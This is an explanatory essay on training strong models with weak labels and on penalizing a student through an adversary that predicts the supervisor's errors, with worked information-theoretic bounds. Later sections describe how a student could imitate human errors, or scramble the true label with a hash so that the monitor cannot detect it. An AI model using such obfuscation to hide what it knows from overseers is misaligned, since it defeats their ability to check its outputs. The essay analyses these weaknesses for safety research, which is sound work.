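# The conflict between fitting weak labels and being uninformative about their errors

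## Weak labels, strong students and a penalty for revealing errors

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor. Some of the labels are wrong, and the person training the model usually cannot tell which. AI safety researchers study this as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face with systems more capable than people. For example, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers who label the code as safe or dangerous will make some mistakes, and the model will be trained on their labels.

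Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied that worry in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) with an experiment that needs no superhuman system, because a small model takes the human's place. They started with a small language model pretrained on a large body of general text and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on one task with correct labels. This model, the supervisor, then labelled new examples, and its answers are the weak labels. Next they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling for the student's performance. The "performance gap recovered" is the fraction of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

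It is an open question whether the student will learn to give the true answer or the supervisor's answer. The two are the same on every example the supervisor got right, and where the supervisor was wrong, training rewards the supervisor's answer. The student might still learn to give the true answer because of its pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels may only need to point to a concept the model already has. Burns and colleagues found that students usually outperform their supervisors, though the margin varied a great deal from task to task.

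Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already named the two outcomes in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many machines to protect a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A "reporter" attached to the model shares its internal computation and answers questions about the scene. People train the reporter on their own answers. The Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault report, gives the clearest test case in its 2022 follow-up, *ELK prize results*. A thief has taken the diamond and hacked the camera so that the picture still shows it in place, and someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A reporter that is a *direct translator* converts the prediction model's information about the scene into human terms, so it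 answers no. A reporter that is a *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, so it answers yes.

The two reporters agree wherever a person would judge correctly, so they score equally on perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that when the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. They mostly leave that case to an appendix, since the tie on perfect labels is already a problem. A weak supervisor's labels contain mistakes from the start.

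### Truth, weak label and error

Take a task with yes/no answers, written 1 and 0. Burns and colleagues converted their language benchmarks to this form, with the two classes roughly equal in size. (They trained on probabilities from the weak model; plain yes/no labels keep the arithmetic short.) For each example:

- Y is the truth, the correct label.
- W is the weak label, the one that the supervisor gives.
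- E is the error indicator, which is 1 where W differs from Y and 0 elsewhere.

Any two of these fix the third. If the weak label is 1 and the error indicator is 1, the truth must be 0.

The student represents the example as an internal state Z and uses Z to compute an output S, which is its answer or score. The *fit loss* measures how badly S predicts W, and does not involve Y. The usual choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the weak label, averaged over examples. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. The loss on an example is 0.15 bits if the student gives the weak label probability 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it gives it probability 0.1.

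Most of the argument uses a small numerical example, the *balanced supervisor*, in which the two classes are equally common and the supervisor mislabels 20% of each.

| | W = 0 | W = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Y = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

E is 1 in the two cells that hold 0.1, so the overall chance of an error is 20%. The weak label W is 1 in half of all examples (0.1 + 0.4), and 0.1 of all examples have W = 1 but a true label Y of 0, so the chance of an error given W = 1 is 0.1/0.5, which is also 20%. The same calculation gives 20% for W = 0 and for either value of Y. So neither W nor Y alone carries any information about E, but an observer who sees both knows E with certainty, by checking whether they match.

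Information theorists' stock example of this pattern is the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, whose output is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats it as the canonical case of information that two variables hold together and neither holds separately. The inputs are usually two independent fair coins, as in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025). Here Y and W are far from independent, since they match 80% of the time, and the pattern holds only because the classes are equally common and errors hit both at the same rate. If either condition fails, at least one of the two labels carries information about E. If only one example in ten had the true label 0, and the supervisor still got 20% of each class wrong, a weak label of 0 would be wrong 69% of the time (0.18 out of 0.26) and a weak label of 1 less than 3% of the time (0.02 out of 0.74).

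### Counting the information in bits

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. The entropy of a variable, H, is the smallest number of yes/no distinctions (bits) that it takes, on average, to specify its value, as *What Is a Macrostate?* puts the definition. For a yes/no variable that equals 1 with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The balanced supervisor has an error rate p of 0.2, so the two terms are 0.464 and 0.258, which sum to an H(E) of 0.722 bits. W and Y each take two values with equal probability, so each has an entropy of 1 bit.

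*Conditional entropy*, H(E|W), is the average uncertainty about E that remains once W is known. The chance of an error is 20% whatever the weak label, so H(E|W) is 0.722 bits, the same as H(E). H(E|Y) is also 0.722 bits, but H(E|Y,W) is 0. *Mutual information*, I(E;W) = H(E) − H(E|W), is the reduction in uncertainty about E from knowing W. E has no mutual information with W or Y alone, but 0.722 bits with the pair. The mutual information between W and Y is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, so a weak label that is right 80% of the time provides a little over a quarter of the information needed to determine the true label.

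Two variables are *independent* when learning the value of one never changes the probabilities of the other, which happens exactly when their mutual information is zero. A student is *uninformative about errors* when its representation Z is independent of E. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states the data processing inequality along with the formulas above. By this inequality, further computation on a variable cannot add information about something else. The student computes its output S from Z, so I(S;E) is never larger than I(Z;E). If Z is independent of E, S is too.

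### The error adversary

A trainer who wants to keep a student from becoming a human simulator might check whether its internal state tracks the supervisor's errors, which is one possible symptom. One proposal is to add a second model, the *error adversary*, which receives Z (or, in a milder version, only S) and outputs a probability that E = 1. The adversary is trained to minimize its log loss on E, and the trainer penalizes the student whenever the adversary does well. A family of 2022 entries to the Alignment Research Center's prize contest aimed more broadly for a reporter that is useless for predicting what humans will believe.

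The adversary can only train on examples where E is known, so someone trustworthy must have checked those weak labels against the truth. This requirement is a real drawback. Burns and colleagues call their setting a particularly difficult case of removing bias from training data because the bias is unknown, and an error adversary needs at least a sample of it.

An adversary that uses no information from the student does best by predicting a 20% chance of error on every example, which gives an average loss of 0.722 bits. An adversary that can determine E perfectly from the student has a loss of 0. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the adversary's success, since always predicting "no error" is right on 80% of examples without using the student at all.

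Write L_fit for the fit loss and L_adv for the adversary's loss. The student's training minimizes

L_fit − λ · L_adv,

while the adversary's training minimizes L_adv. The penalty weight λ is zero or positive, and the minus sign means that the student's objective improves when the adversary fails. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, analysed an objective of this form and showed that the loss of an ideal adversary equals a conditional entropy, which in the present notation is H(E|Z). The supervisor alone determines H(E), so subtracting λ · H(E|Z) amounts to adding λ · I(E;Z), up to a constant. In other words, the student pays λ for each bit that it reveals about the errors. With the balanced supervisor and λ = 1, complete exposure costs 0.722 bits on top of the fit loss; with λ = 10 it costs 7.22.

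In practice, training alternates between the two models, and Louppe and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this procedure converges when the adversary gets only a finite number of steps per round. The adversary's competence also matters. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, report that an adversary that is too competent leaves the main model with weak gradients (the signals used to adjust each parameter), and one that is too incompetent leaves it with uninformative ones. When the adversary fails, it may therefore be because Z is independent of E or because the adversary is poorly trained.

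Adversarial training of this kind predates its use on weak labels. Edwards and Storkey trace it to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. They used it to learn representations from which an adversary could not predict a person's gender or race, so that decisions based on those representations would not depend on either. They were inspired by a method for adapting a model from one kind of data to another, such as from film reviews to book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a network to minimize its label loss minus λ times the loss of a classifier that guesses which of the two sources an example came from. They did this by adding a layer that leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass and reverses the sign of the gradient on the backward pass.

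In these uses, the variable that the adversary predicts (gender, or the source of a review) is defined separately from the label that the network has to learn, though the two may correlate strongly or hardly at all. The error indicator E is different because it is defined by comparing the training target W with the truth.

### The claim that the two terms conflict

That difference leads to an objection to the whole scheme. The fit loss reaches its minimum only when the student reproduces the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues say that with infinite training data, plain fitting should end in perfect imitation and a recovered gap of zero. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that train a student to match a token distribution defined by the teacher, where the optimum is the weak model's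 own behaviour or a target derived from it. According to the objection, a student that gives the wrong answer on exactly the examples the supervisor got wrong must encode which examples those are, so an adversary can read E off the student. Every improvement in fit would then raise the penalty, and λ would only determine which of the two terms is minimized at the expense of the other.

A bound from Louppe and colleagues shows how strong this claim is. Applied to weak labels, it means that the combined objective cannot fall below H(W|X) − λ · H(E), where X is the student's input. The term H(W|X) is the part of the weak label that no student could predict from the input, and it is zero if the supervisor always gives the same input the same label. The objective reaches the bound only if a single student fits the weak labels as well as any student could and is also independent of E. Where no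 such student exists, a model can be optimal or independent but not both, and λ selects a point on the trade-off between them. Louppe and colleagues attribute such cases to a hidden variable that directly shapes the boundary between the classes. The error indicator looks like an extreme case of such a variable, since it marks exactly where the boundary for W departs from the boundary for Y. The objection is therefore equivalent to the claim that the bound can never be reached with weak labels.

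This is false without further conditions, and the balanced supervisor gives a counterexample. Suppose the supervisor always gives the same input the same label, and the student's representation contains only W. The student's fit loss is 0. The adversary sees a variable that is independent of E, so its loss is the full 0.722 bits, and the student meets the bound exactly for every λ. The student repeats all of the supervisor's errors, but its representation contains nothing that distinguishes them from the correct labels. For the conflict to appear in this example, the representation has to keep some information about the true label as well as the weak label, so that the adversary can compare them. A strong pretrained model may well keep that information, but fitting the weak labels does not require it.

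The objection also assumes that the student absorbs the errors, which some theory contradicts. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive bounds for a student that cannot fit its teacher's mistakes without incurring additional error elsewhere, and attribute the student's advantage to this constraint. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear learners with squared loss, where a student inherits only the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors in two worlds have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The two worlds differ only in whether the student can represent the large component of the supervisor's error.

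Whether a student outperforms its teacher can depend on the amount of data, even when the two have the same capacity. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) fit a linear teacher to noisy examples, then train a student of the same kind, by the same rule, only on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. The student beats the teacher only when the number of predictions falls in an intermediate range, because it lacks signal with too few and inherits the teacher's noise with too many. These regression experiments include no adversary, so they do not measure the conflict directly. They do suggest that the number of weak labels may affect how much of the supervisor's error an adversary could find in the student.

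## The argument that a good fit reveals the errors, premise by premise

The counterexample with the balanced supervisor works because the student's representation holds W and has lost Y. Call a student like that an *imitator*, and call one whose representation holds only Y a *truth-teller*. The objection really concerns a student that keeps both labels, as its steps show when written out:

1. An observer who sees Z can work out the weak label W.
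2. An observer who sees Z can also work out the truth Y.
3. The adversary can do both and compare the results.

Therefore the adversary can predict E from Z.

Real observers will sometimes get Y and W wrong, so it matters how many mistakes they can make before the argument fails. Two short proofs, worked out here from the definitions, establish that limit.

### How much error the argument tolerates

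A *decoder* is any rule that takes Z and returns a guess. Suppose one decoder tries to guess the true label and is wrong on a fraction *a* of examples, and another tries to guess the weak label and is wrong on a fraction *b*. The adversary runs both and predicts "the supervisor erred" whenever the two guesses differ.

The adversary's prediction is right when both decoders guess right. It is also right when both guess wrong, because flipping both answers does not change whether they match. So the prediction is wrong only when exactly one decoder is wrong, which happens on at most a + b of the examples.

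With the balanced supervisor and two decoders that each fail 5% of the time, the adversary is wrong on at most 10% of examples, compared with 20% for an adversary that ignores the student. A guess at E that is wrong 10% of the time leaves at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty (the entropy of an event with a 10% chance). E initially had 0.722 bits, so the student reveals at least 0.253 bits about E.

Now run the argument backwards. Suppose Z is independent of E, and let p be the supervisor's error rate. Whatever rule the adversary uses, it predicts an error on some fraction q of examples, and that prediction has nothing to do with where the errors are. It is therefore wrong with probability

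p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p),

which is at least p when p is below one half. But the comparison of the two decoders is one such rule, and it is wrong on at most a + b of the examples. Hence

a + b ≥ p.

If a student is uninformative about the errors, the error rates for recovering the truth and the weak labels from Z must add up to at least p. With the balanced supervisor p is 20%, so if an observer can recover the truth from Z with 5% error, no decoder can recover the weak labels from Z with less than 15% error.

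Nobody can improve this bound, because a rather artificial student meets it exactly. For each example, the student tosses a biased coin, then stores either Y or W according to the result, along with a mark that records which one it stored. Where Y and W agree, the stored answer is right about both. Where they differ, it is right about one and wrong about the other. So the two error rates always add up to exactly p. With the balanced supervisor, the stored answer is also independent of E, since neither Y nor W carries any information about E alone and the coin has no connection to either. The mark does not help the adversary. (The student must toss only once per example. If it tossed again each time it saw the same input, two different answers would give the error away.)

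The entropy version needs even less work. Y and W together determine E, so uncertainty about E cannot exceed uncertainty about the pair, and uncertainty about the pair cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each:

H(E|Z) ≤ H(Y,W|Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(W|Z).

If Z is independent of E, the left side is the full H(E), so with the balanced supervisor the two terms on the right must add up to at least 0.722 bits. The student with the coin meets this bound too:

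| Share of examples on which the student stores the truth | Error in decoding Y | Error in decoding W | H(Y\|Z), bits | H(W\|Z), bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (truth-teller) | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0.722 |
| 75% | 5% | 15% | 0.180 | 0.541 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| 25% | 15% | 5% | 0.541 | 0.180 |
| 0% (imitator) | 20% | 0% | 0.722 | 0 |

Every student in the table is perfectly uninformative about errors. They differ in which label they sacrifice.

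The entropy version also connects directly to the training objective. The fit loss, measured in bits, can never be lower than H(W|Z), because no predictor that works from Z can do better than that. Substituting it and rearranging gives

I(E;Z) ≥ H(E) − H(Y|Z) − L_fit.

Suppose the student keeps all the information about the truth, so that H(Y|Z) is 0. Then each bit by which training lowers the fit loss below H(E) raises the minimum information the student reveals about the errors by one bit. This is the conflict that the objection describes. If the student loses information about the truth, H(Y|Z) grows, and the inequality may not require the student to reveal anything about the errors.

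### A good fit needs the weak label but not the truth

The premise that Z reveals the weak label follows almost directly from a good fit. If the student gives the weak label a probability of one half or less, its log loss on that example is at least 1 bit. The fraction of weak labels that the student gets wrong is therefore at most its average fit loss in bits, so a fit loss of 0.05 bits guarantees that the output S alone recovers W with at most 5% error.

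That guarantee covers only the examples used to measure the loss. A large student can memorize its training labels and still disagree with the supervisor on new inputs. In synthetic tests, Burns and colleagues found that students copied errors that were easy to simulate, and they argue that a student can average out errors it cannot predict. A low training loss may therefore be weak evidence of how well the adversary can recover W on new examples.

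The truth premise has no such support, since an imitator fits the weak labels perfectly after losing the truth.

The large model is used for its prior knowledge, but this does not guarantee the truth premise, because the model may lose that knowledge in fine-tuning or stop using it at the layer that the adversary reads. Whether this happens is an empirical matter. Compression could also favour the imitator more generally. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center received proposals to compress the prediction model's state, keeping enough to answer questions but discarding whatever would show what a person will believe. Its counterexample is a compressor that simulates what a person would conclude and encodes only that conclusion. The resulting code repeats the person's errors, and it is shorter than any code that would permit a direct translation because it can leave out every fact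 that means nothing to the person. The Center was unsure whether such a compressor is computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor would imitate people in some places and translate directly in others.

An imitator reveals nothing about the supervisor's errors only if weak labels of 0 and 1 are equally likely to be wrong. In the earlier case, where one example in ten has the true label 0 and the supervisor gets 20% of each class wrong, a weak label of 0 is wrong 69% of the time. So the imitator reveals 0.358 of the 0.722 bits about E without holding any extra information about the truth. An adversary that flags every weak label of 0 as an error is wrong on 10% of all examples, compared with 20% for one that never flags anything. With such a supervisor, the fit loss and the penalty conflict even for an imitator. The three premises are therefore enough for the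 conclusion but not always necessary.

### Comparing two labels takes a nonlinear adversary

Now suppose Z contains both labels, as two coordinates that are each 0 or 1. The adversary still has to combine them to predict E, and a simple adversary may be unable to do so because E is the exclusive-or of Y and W.

Picture the four combinations as the corners of a square. The supervisor is right at (0,0) and (1,1) and wrong at (0,1) and (1,0), so the errors lie on one diagonal and the correct labels on the other, and no straight line separates them. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) recalls this as a long-standing criticism of neural networks, which goes back to Minsky and Papert in 1969: a network with a single layer cannot compute an exclusive-or. One hidden layer is enough. For example, with the function ReLU(x), which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise,

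E = ReLU(Y + W) − 2 · ReLU(Y + W − 1).

With the balanced supervisor, a linear adversary is worse off than the picture suggests, because E has zero covariance with W, with Y, and so with every weighted sum of the two. The covariance between E and W is the average of E·W minus the product of their averages. E and W are both 1 on 10% of examples, and the product of their averages is 0.2 × 0.5, also 10%. The same calculation applies to Y.

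*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) studies *concept erasure*, which means removing a chosen piece of information from a model's internal state. It defines a representation as *linearly guarded* against a concept when no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex (bowl-shaped) loss, such as log loss or squared error. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same in every class of the concept, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the concept.

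One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For any convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. If the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the class's average point. So if all classes share the same average point, a linear predictor does no better than one that returns a single fixed value everywhere. In the balanced example, the two kinds of error average to the point (½, ½), as do the two kinds of correct label. A linear adversary trained with log loss will therefore predict a 20% chance of error for every example, although the pair (Y, W) determines E with certainty.

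LEACE is also the name of the erasure method that Belrose and colleagues built on this theorem. It makes a representation linearly guarded with the smallest possible change in average squared distance. It first centres the data and rescales it so the variance is the same in every direction. It then finds the part of the data that lies along directions that covary with the concept, undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it. In the balanced example no direction covaries with E, so the method subtracts nothing. A trainer could run LEACE on a student that keeps both labels, leave the student unchanged, and have a proof that it is linearly guarded against E.

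How the trainer scores the adversary matters here. Consider the linear rule "predict an error whenever W − Y is greater than ½". It finds every case where the supervisor wrongly answered 1 but none where the supervisor wrongly answered 0, so it is right on 90% of examples, compared with 80% for an adversary that never predicts an error. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. But adversaries are usually trained by minimizing log loss, which does not push them toward this rule.

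A linear adversary can also recover E if it treats the examples with each weak label separately. An error means Y = 0 among examples with W = 1 and Y = 1 among examples with W = 0, so a linear rule based on Y predicts E perfectly within each group. The two rules have opposite slopes, and they cancel when the groups are pooled. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this sort of leak in image representations that hospitals might share instead of the images. The representations should support one task, such as detecting a collapsed lung, and conceal something else, such as whether the patient has a chest tube. After erasure with LEACE, an attack on the pooled data did worse than guessing the chest tube from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure seemed to have worked. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the tube remained detectable. The team found similar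 leaks in all four general-purpose vision models it tested on 85 pairs of attributes from a set of face photographs.

He and colleagues then changed LEACE so that it removes the differences in averages within each group of the permitted task. With the weak label as the permitted task and E as the thing to conceal, their method would delete the Y coordinate from the student that keeps both labels, because within each group the averages for errors and correct labels differ only in Y. What is left depends only on W, so in this example the more thorough eraser turns a student that keeps the true label into one that only imitates the weak label.

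A linear adversary is a reasonable choice. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an earlier erasure method, RLACE, as an adversarial game between a linear predictor and a linear transformation that tries to defeat it, which is a simpler version of the error adversary's set-up. Belrose and colleagues defend linear methods because neural networks seem to store concepts as directions in their internal state, so fundamentally nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. If networks also store the exclusive-or of two concepts as its own direction, a linear adversary could read E directly and the combination premise would hold.

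### Whether language models store exclusive-ors

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) ran experiments to refute a claim of this sort, which he considered absurd. Rohin Shah had suggested, in a discussion of a Google DeepMind paper, that when a language model represents two yes/no features linearly, it will often represent their exclusive-or linearly as well, even when it has no obvious use for it.

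Marks used the language model Llama-2-13B and simple statements about cities, such as that Calgary is in Canada, together with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three yes/no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained the word "not", and whether it was true. He recorded the model's internal state in the fourteenth layer, at the full stop that ends each statement, and trained *linear probes* on it. These are linear classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, so a linear error adversary is a linear probe for E.

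Marks found that a probe could detect the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", although he had expected it to fail on a combination with no particular meaning. In every case he tried, he found probes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on exclusive-ors, even when the text was random and followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". He also subtracted the average state of the negated statements from each negated statement's state, and did the same for the unnegated statements. No linear probe could then detect the word "not", but probes could still detect its exclusive-or with the other features.

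To check whether a large network produces such directions by chance, Marks shuffled the model's weights and ran the probes again. The probes still picked up the name and the negation, but they no longer beat 75% on the exclusive-or. When all four combinations are equally common, 75% is the baseline, because a linear rule for "one or the other or both" matches the exclusive-or on three of the four. So the trained network had computed something about the exclusive-or that the shuffled one had not.

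The results puzzled Marks for two reasons. First, if someone trains a probe for feature A on data in which feature B is always absent, A and the exclusive-or of A and B are identical on those data. The probe should therefore learn a mixture of the two directions and fall to 50% accuracy once B is present, but in practice probes often generalize better than that. Second, if a model stores the exclusive-or of every pair of features, and then of those exclusive-ors with one another, N features become about 2^N.

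Several readers replied under the post with explanations and with results of their own:

- One proposed that the model represents basic features more strongly than derived ones, so that a probe mostly picks up the basic direction. Marks's own plots support this to some degree. The name and the negation appear among the three directions in which the model's state varies most, whereas their exclusive-or only becomes visible from about the sixth.
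- Another suggested that the exclusive-or is a side effect of interference. If the model computes feature A slightly differently when B is present, and the difference is systematic, a probe can use it.
- A third tried the experiment on a different model with product reviews, and got above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on the exclusive-or. The commenter had low confidence in this result.
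- In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training, step 16,000.
- Some readers noticed that several of Marks's control probes scored below 50%, which should not happen with a large, clean test set. Marks traced this to his data. He had only 1,500 statements of each kind, against a state with 5,120 dimensions, and splitting so small a set into training and test parts had made the two parts dependent on each other. He reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs as a check.

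One reader also settled the counting worry with a proof based on a theorem of Forster's. If linear probes can read every possible exclusive-or of n features from a state, including those that involve many features at once, the state must have at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions the limit is 24 features, so the model cannot be storing all the exclusive-ors of everything it represents. But it could still store the exclusive-or of any particular pair of features, and an error adversary needs only one such pair.

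Newgas (2025) describes a mechanism in *Compressed Computation*. He trained small one-hidden-layer networks to compute the logical "and" of every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. In the trained networks, each neuron's input weights took one of only two values, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, according to which value they apply to each input. Because the four classes respond differently, a weighted sum of their outputs can reproduce any yes/no function of the pair, including exclusive-or, which the networks were not trained to compute.

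However, reading the exclusive-or takes larger weights. In Newgas's worked example, the weights for a single input are 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, and those for the exclusive-or are 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3, about 2.4 times as large overall. Training usually penalizes large weights, and Newgas argues that this is why probes tend to learn the basic features and still generalize. The same penalty would make E harder for a linear error adversary to read, because reading E takes larger weights.

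It is uncertain how far these results support the combination premise. Marks warned that a probe meant to detect true statements might instead detect statements that people think are true. E is the exclusive-or of almost the same two features, with the weak supervisor in place of people, but none of his experiments tested that pair. All of the models he probed had also been trained without pressure to hide the exclusive-or, and an error penalty applies that pressure. If the student stores E along a separate direction, the penalty can remove that direction while leaving those for Y and W intact. The linear adversary can then do no better than a constant guess. The trainer needs an adversary with at least one hidden layer to make the combination premise safe.

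### Information that the adversary cannot use

A hidden layer solves the exclusive-or, but the difficulty is more general. An adversary's loss shows only the information that adversary managed to extract, whereas mutual information includes everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. Belrose and colleagues use a quantity between the two, the *predictive V-information*, which is the amount that predictors from a chosen family V can use. It never exceeds the mutual information. For the pair (Y, W) and the balanced supervisor, linear predictors can use 0 bits of information about E, although the mutual information is 0.722 bits. Stronger predictors narrow such gaps, but a student could in principle create new ones.

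The 2022 contest produced a counterexample of this sort to the proposals for a reporter that is useless for predicting what people will believe. Those proposals rested on the idea that a human simulator has to contain some model of the human, so a trainer might recognize it by how much it helps with other predictions about people. The Alignment Research Center listed several ways to test for this, including training an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, measuring how far one must perturb the reporter before it predicts people well, and looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of human behaviour. One entrant's version is particularly close to an error adversary. It trains one model to predict human answers and a detector to guess that model's activations from the reporter's, and it penalizes the reporter when the detector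 succeeds.

All of these tests need a definition of "predicting human behaviour" that differs from "answering questions well", because the honest answer and the human's answer are the same on most training examples. The Center suggested using questions the person is unsure about, which are absent from the training data, or asking for the person's own estimates of their uncertainty. The error indicator is a more precise target than either, but using it requires knowing the truth on some examples.

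The counterexample is a *deliberately obfuscated* human simulator. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another purpose. The extreme case uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning anything useful from its code. The Center notes that such obfuscation is widely considered plausible, and that much simpler scrambling would defeat each concrete proposal. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly, it remains simpler and faster even with the scrambling added, so training could select the scrambled simulator. An auxiliary model would gain nothing from access to this simulator, because unscrambling it may be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

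A student trained on weak labels has less freedom to hide things, because it must output the weak label, and an adversary that sees the output can read W from it. But the student can still scramble the true label. Suppose Z contains the weak label, the text of the example and a scrambled copy of Y, which the student has flipped or left alone according to one bit of a cryptographic hash of the text (a fixed function whose output looks random). The student's later layers can compute the same bit and undo the flip. Anyone who knows the scrambling method can recover both labels, so Z contains all 0.722 bits of information about E. The scrambled copy looks random to an adversary that does not know the method and cannot judge the example from its text, so the adversary's loss stays at 0.722 bits, as it would if the student were an imitator.

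This is a worst-case argument, and it does not show that gradient descent would find such a scheme. Scrambling the truth takes computation, and the fit loss does not reward the student for keeping the truth in any form, so discarding it may be easier. But because such a scheme is possible, the error rate *a* in the decoding bound has to refer to the best truth decoder that the adversary can learn. If scrambling raises that rate to 20%, which the adversary could match by treating the weak label as always right, the bound allows the student to fit the weak labels perfectly and still encode the truth while the adversary finds none of the errors.

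## How the conflict depends on what the adversary sees

A trainer can let the adversary read the student's internal state or show it only the student's answer. The trainer can also show it the answer together with the true label, the weak label or the input. The same student can receive no penalty under one kind of access and the maximum penalty under another.

The table gives the number of bits that each of three students reveals about the balanced supervisor's errors, out of a possible 0.722. The student that keeps both labels gives the weak one as its answer here, because the fit loss rewards that. Each entry counts only what the student adds to what the adversary already has. For example, if the adversary has the truth, the entry for the answer is I(S;E|Y) = H(E|Y) − H(E|Y,S).

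| The adversary sees | Imitator | Truth-teller | Student that keeps both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal state | 0 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Answer and truth | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Answer and weak label | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Internal state and truth | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| Internal state and weak label | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Answer or internal state, and input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

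### Yes/no answers alone

A yes/no answer helps the adversary only if the supervisor's error rate differs between the examples where the student answers yes and those where it answers no. With the balanced supervisor, the error rate is 20% for both answers, whether the student is the imitator or the truth-teller. The two students therefore get the same penalty and differ only in fit loss, which is lower for the imitator.

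Some students incur a penalty even when the adversary sees only their answers. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of examples, and a student corrects its wrong yeses but repeats its wrong noes. The supervisor is never wrong where this student answers yes, but is wrong on a third of the examples where it answers no, so the student's answers give the adversary 0.171 bits of information about the supervisor's errors. This student is right on 90% of examples. A student that corrected a random half of each kind of mistake would be equally accurate but reveal nothing about the errors. So when the adversary sees only answers, the penalty applies mostly to uneven corrections.

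Fairness research has a close parallel. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a predictor against an adversary that guesses a protected variable, such as gender. They proved that if an ideal adversary sees only the prediction and does no better than guessing from the base rates, the prediction is independent of the protected variable, a condition called *demographic parity*. With E in place of gender, demographic parity means that the student answers yes equally often on mislabelled and correctly labelled examples.

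An adversary that reads only the output also doesn't limit what the student computes internally. In a toy test, Zhang and colleagues gave a predictor a protected variable r and a noisy measurement u that is correlated with r. Ordinary training put a weight of 0.7 on both. Training against the adversary changed the weights to 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r. The output no longer depended on r, but the model was using r to cancel the part of it that came in through u. A student could likewise use an internal estimate of where the supervisor errs to keep any trace of the errors out of its answers.

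### Graded scores

In practice the adversary receives a score, because a hard yes or no gives no gradient for training the student. Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the probabilities from the predictor's output layer, and Louppe and colleagues point out that their results need only a single score per example. A score reflects the student's confidence as well as its answer, and that confidence can reveal errors in the weak labels.

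Suppose half of the inputs are easy and half are hard, with both classes equally common in each half. The weak label has a 5% chance of being wrong on an easy input and a 40% chance on a hard one. A truthful student whose score is the probability that the weak label is 1 gives an easy input 0.95 if the truth is yes and 0.05 if it is no. For a hard input, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. These scores match the frequencies of the weak labels, so the average log loss is the entropy of a 5% event on the easy half (0.286 bits) and of a 40% event on the hard half (0.971 bits), or 0.629 bits overall.

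If the student is still truthful but equally confident everywhere, its best single level of confidence is 77.5%, because the supervisor is wrong on 22.5% of all inputs. The loss then rises by 0.14 bits to 0.769 bits.

An adversary that sees the student's graded scores can tell how likely each weak label is to be wrong. The chance of an error is 5% when the score is 0.95 or 0.05, and 40% when it is 0.6 or 0.4. The adversary's loss is 0.629 bits, compared with 0.769 bits if it ignores the student, so the scores reveal 0.14 bits about the errors. The adversary's loss equals the student's loss on the weak labels because the student always favours the true answer, so the weak label goes against the student exactly when the supervisor has erred.

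A truthful student therefore reveals one bit of information about the errors for each bit of fit it gains from graded confidence. Graded confidence gives a lower total loss than uniform confidence if the penalty weight λ is below 1, and a higher one if λ is above 1.

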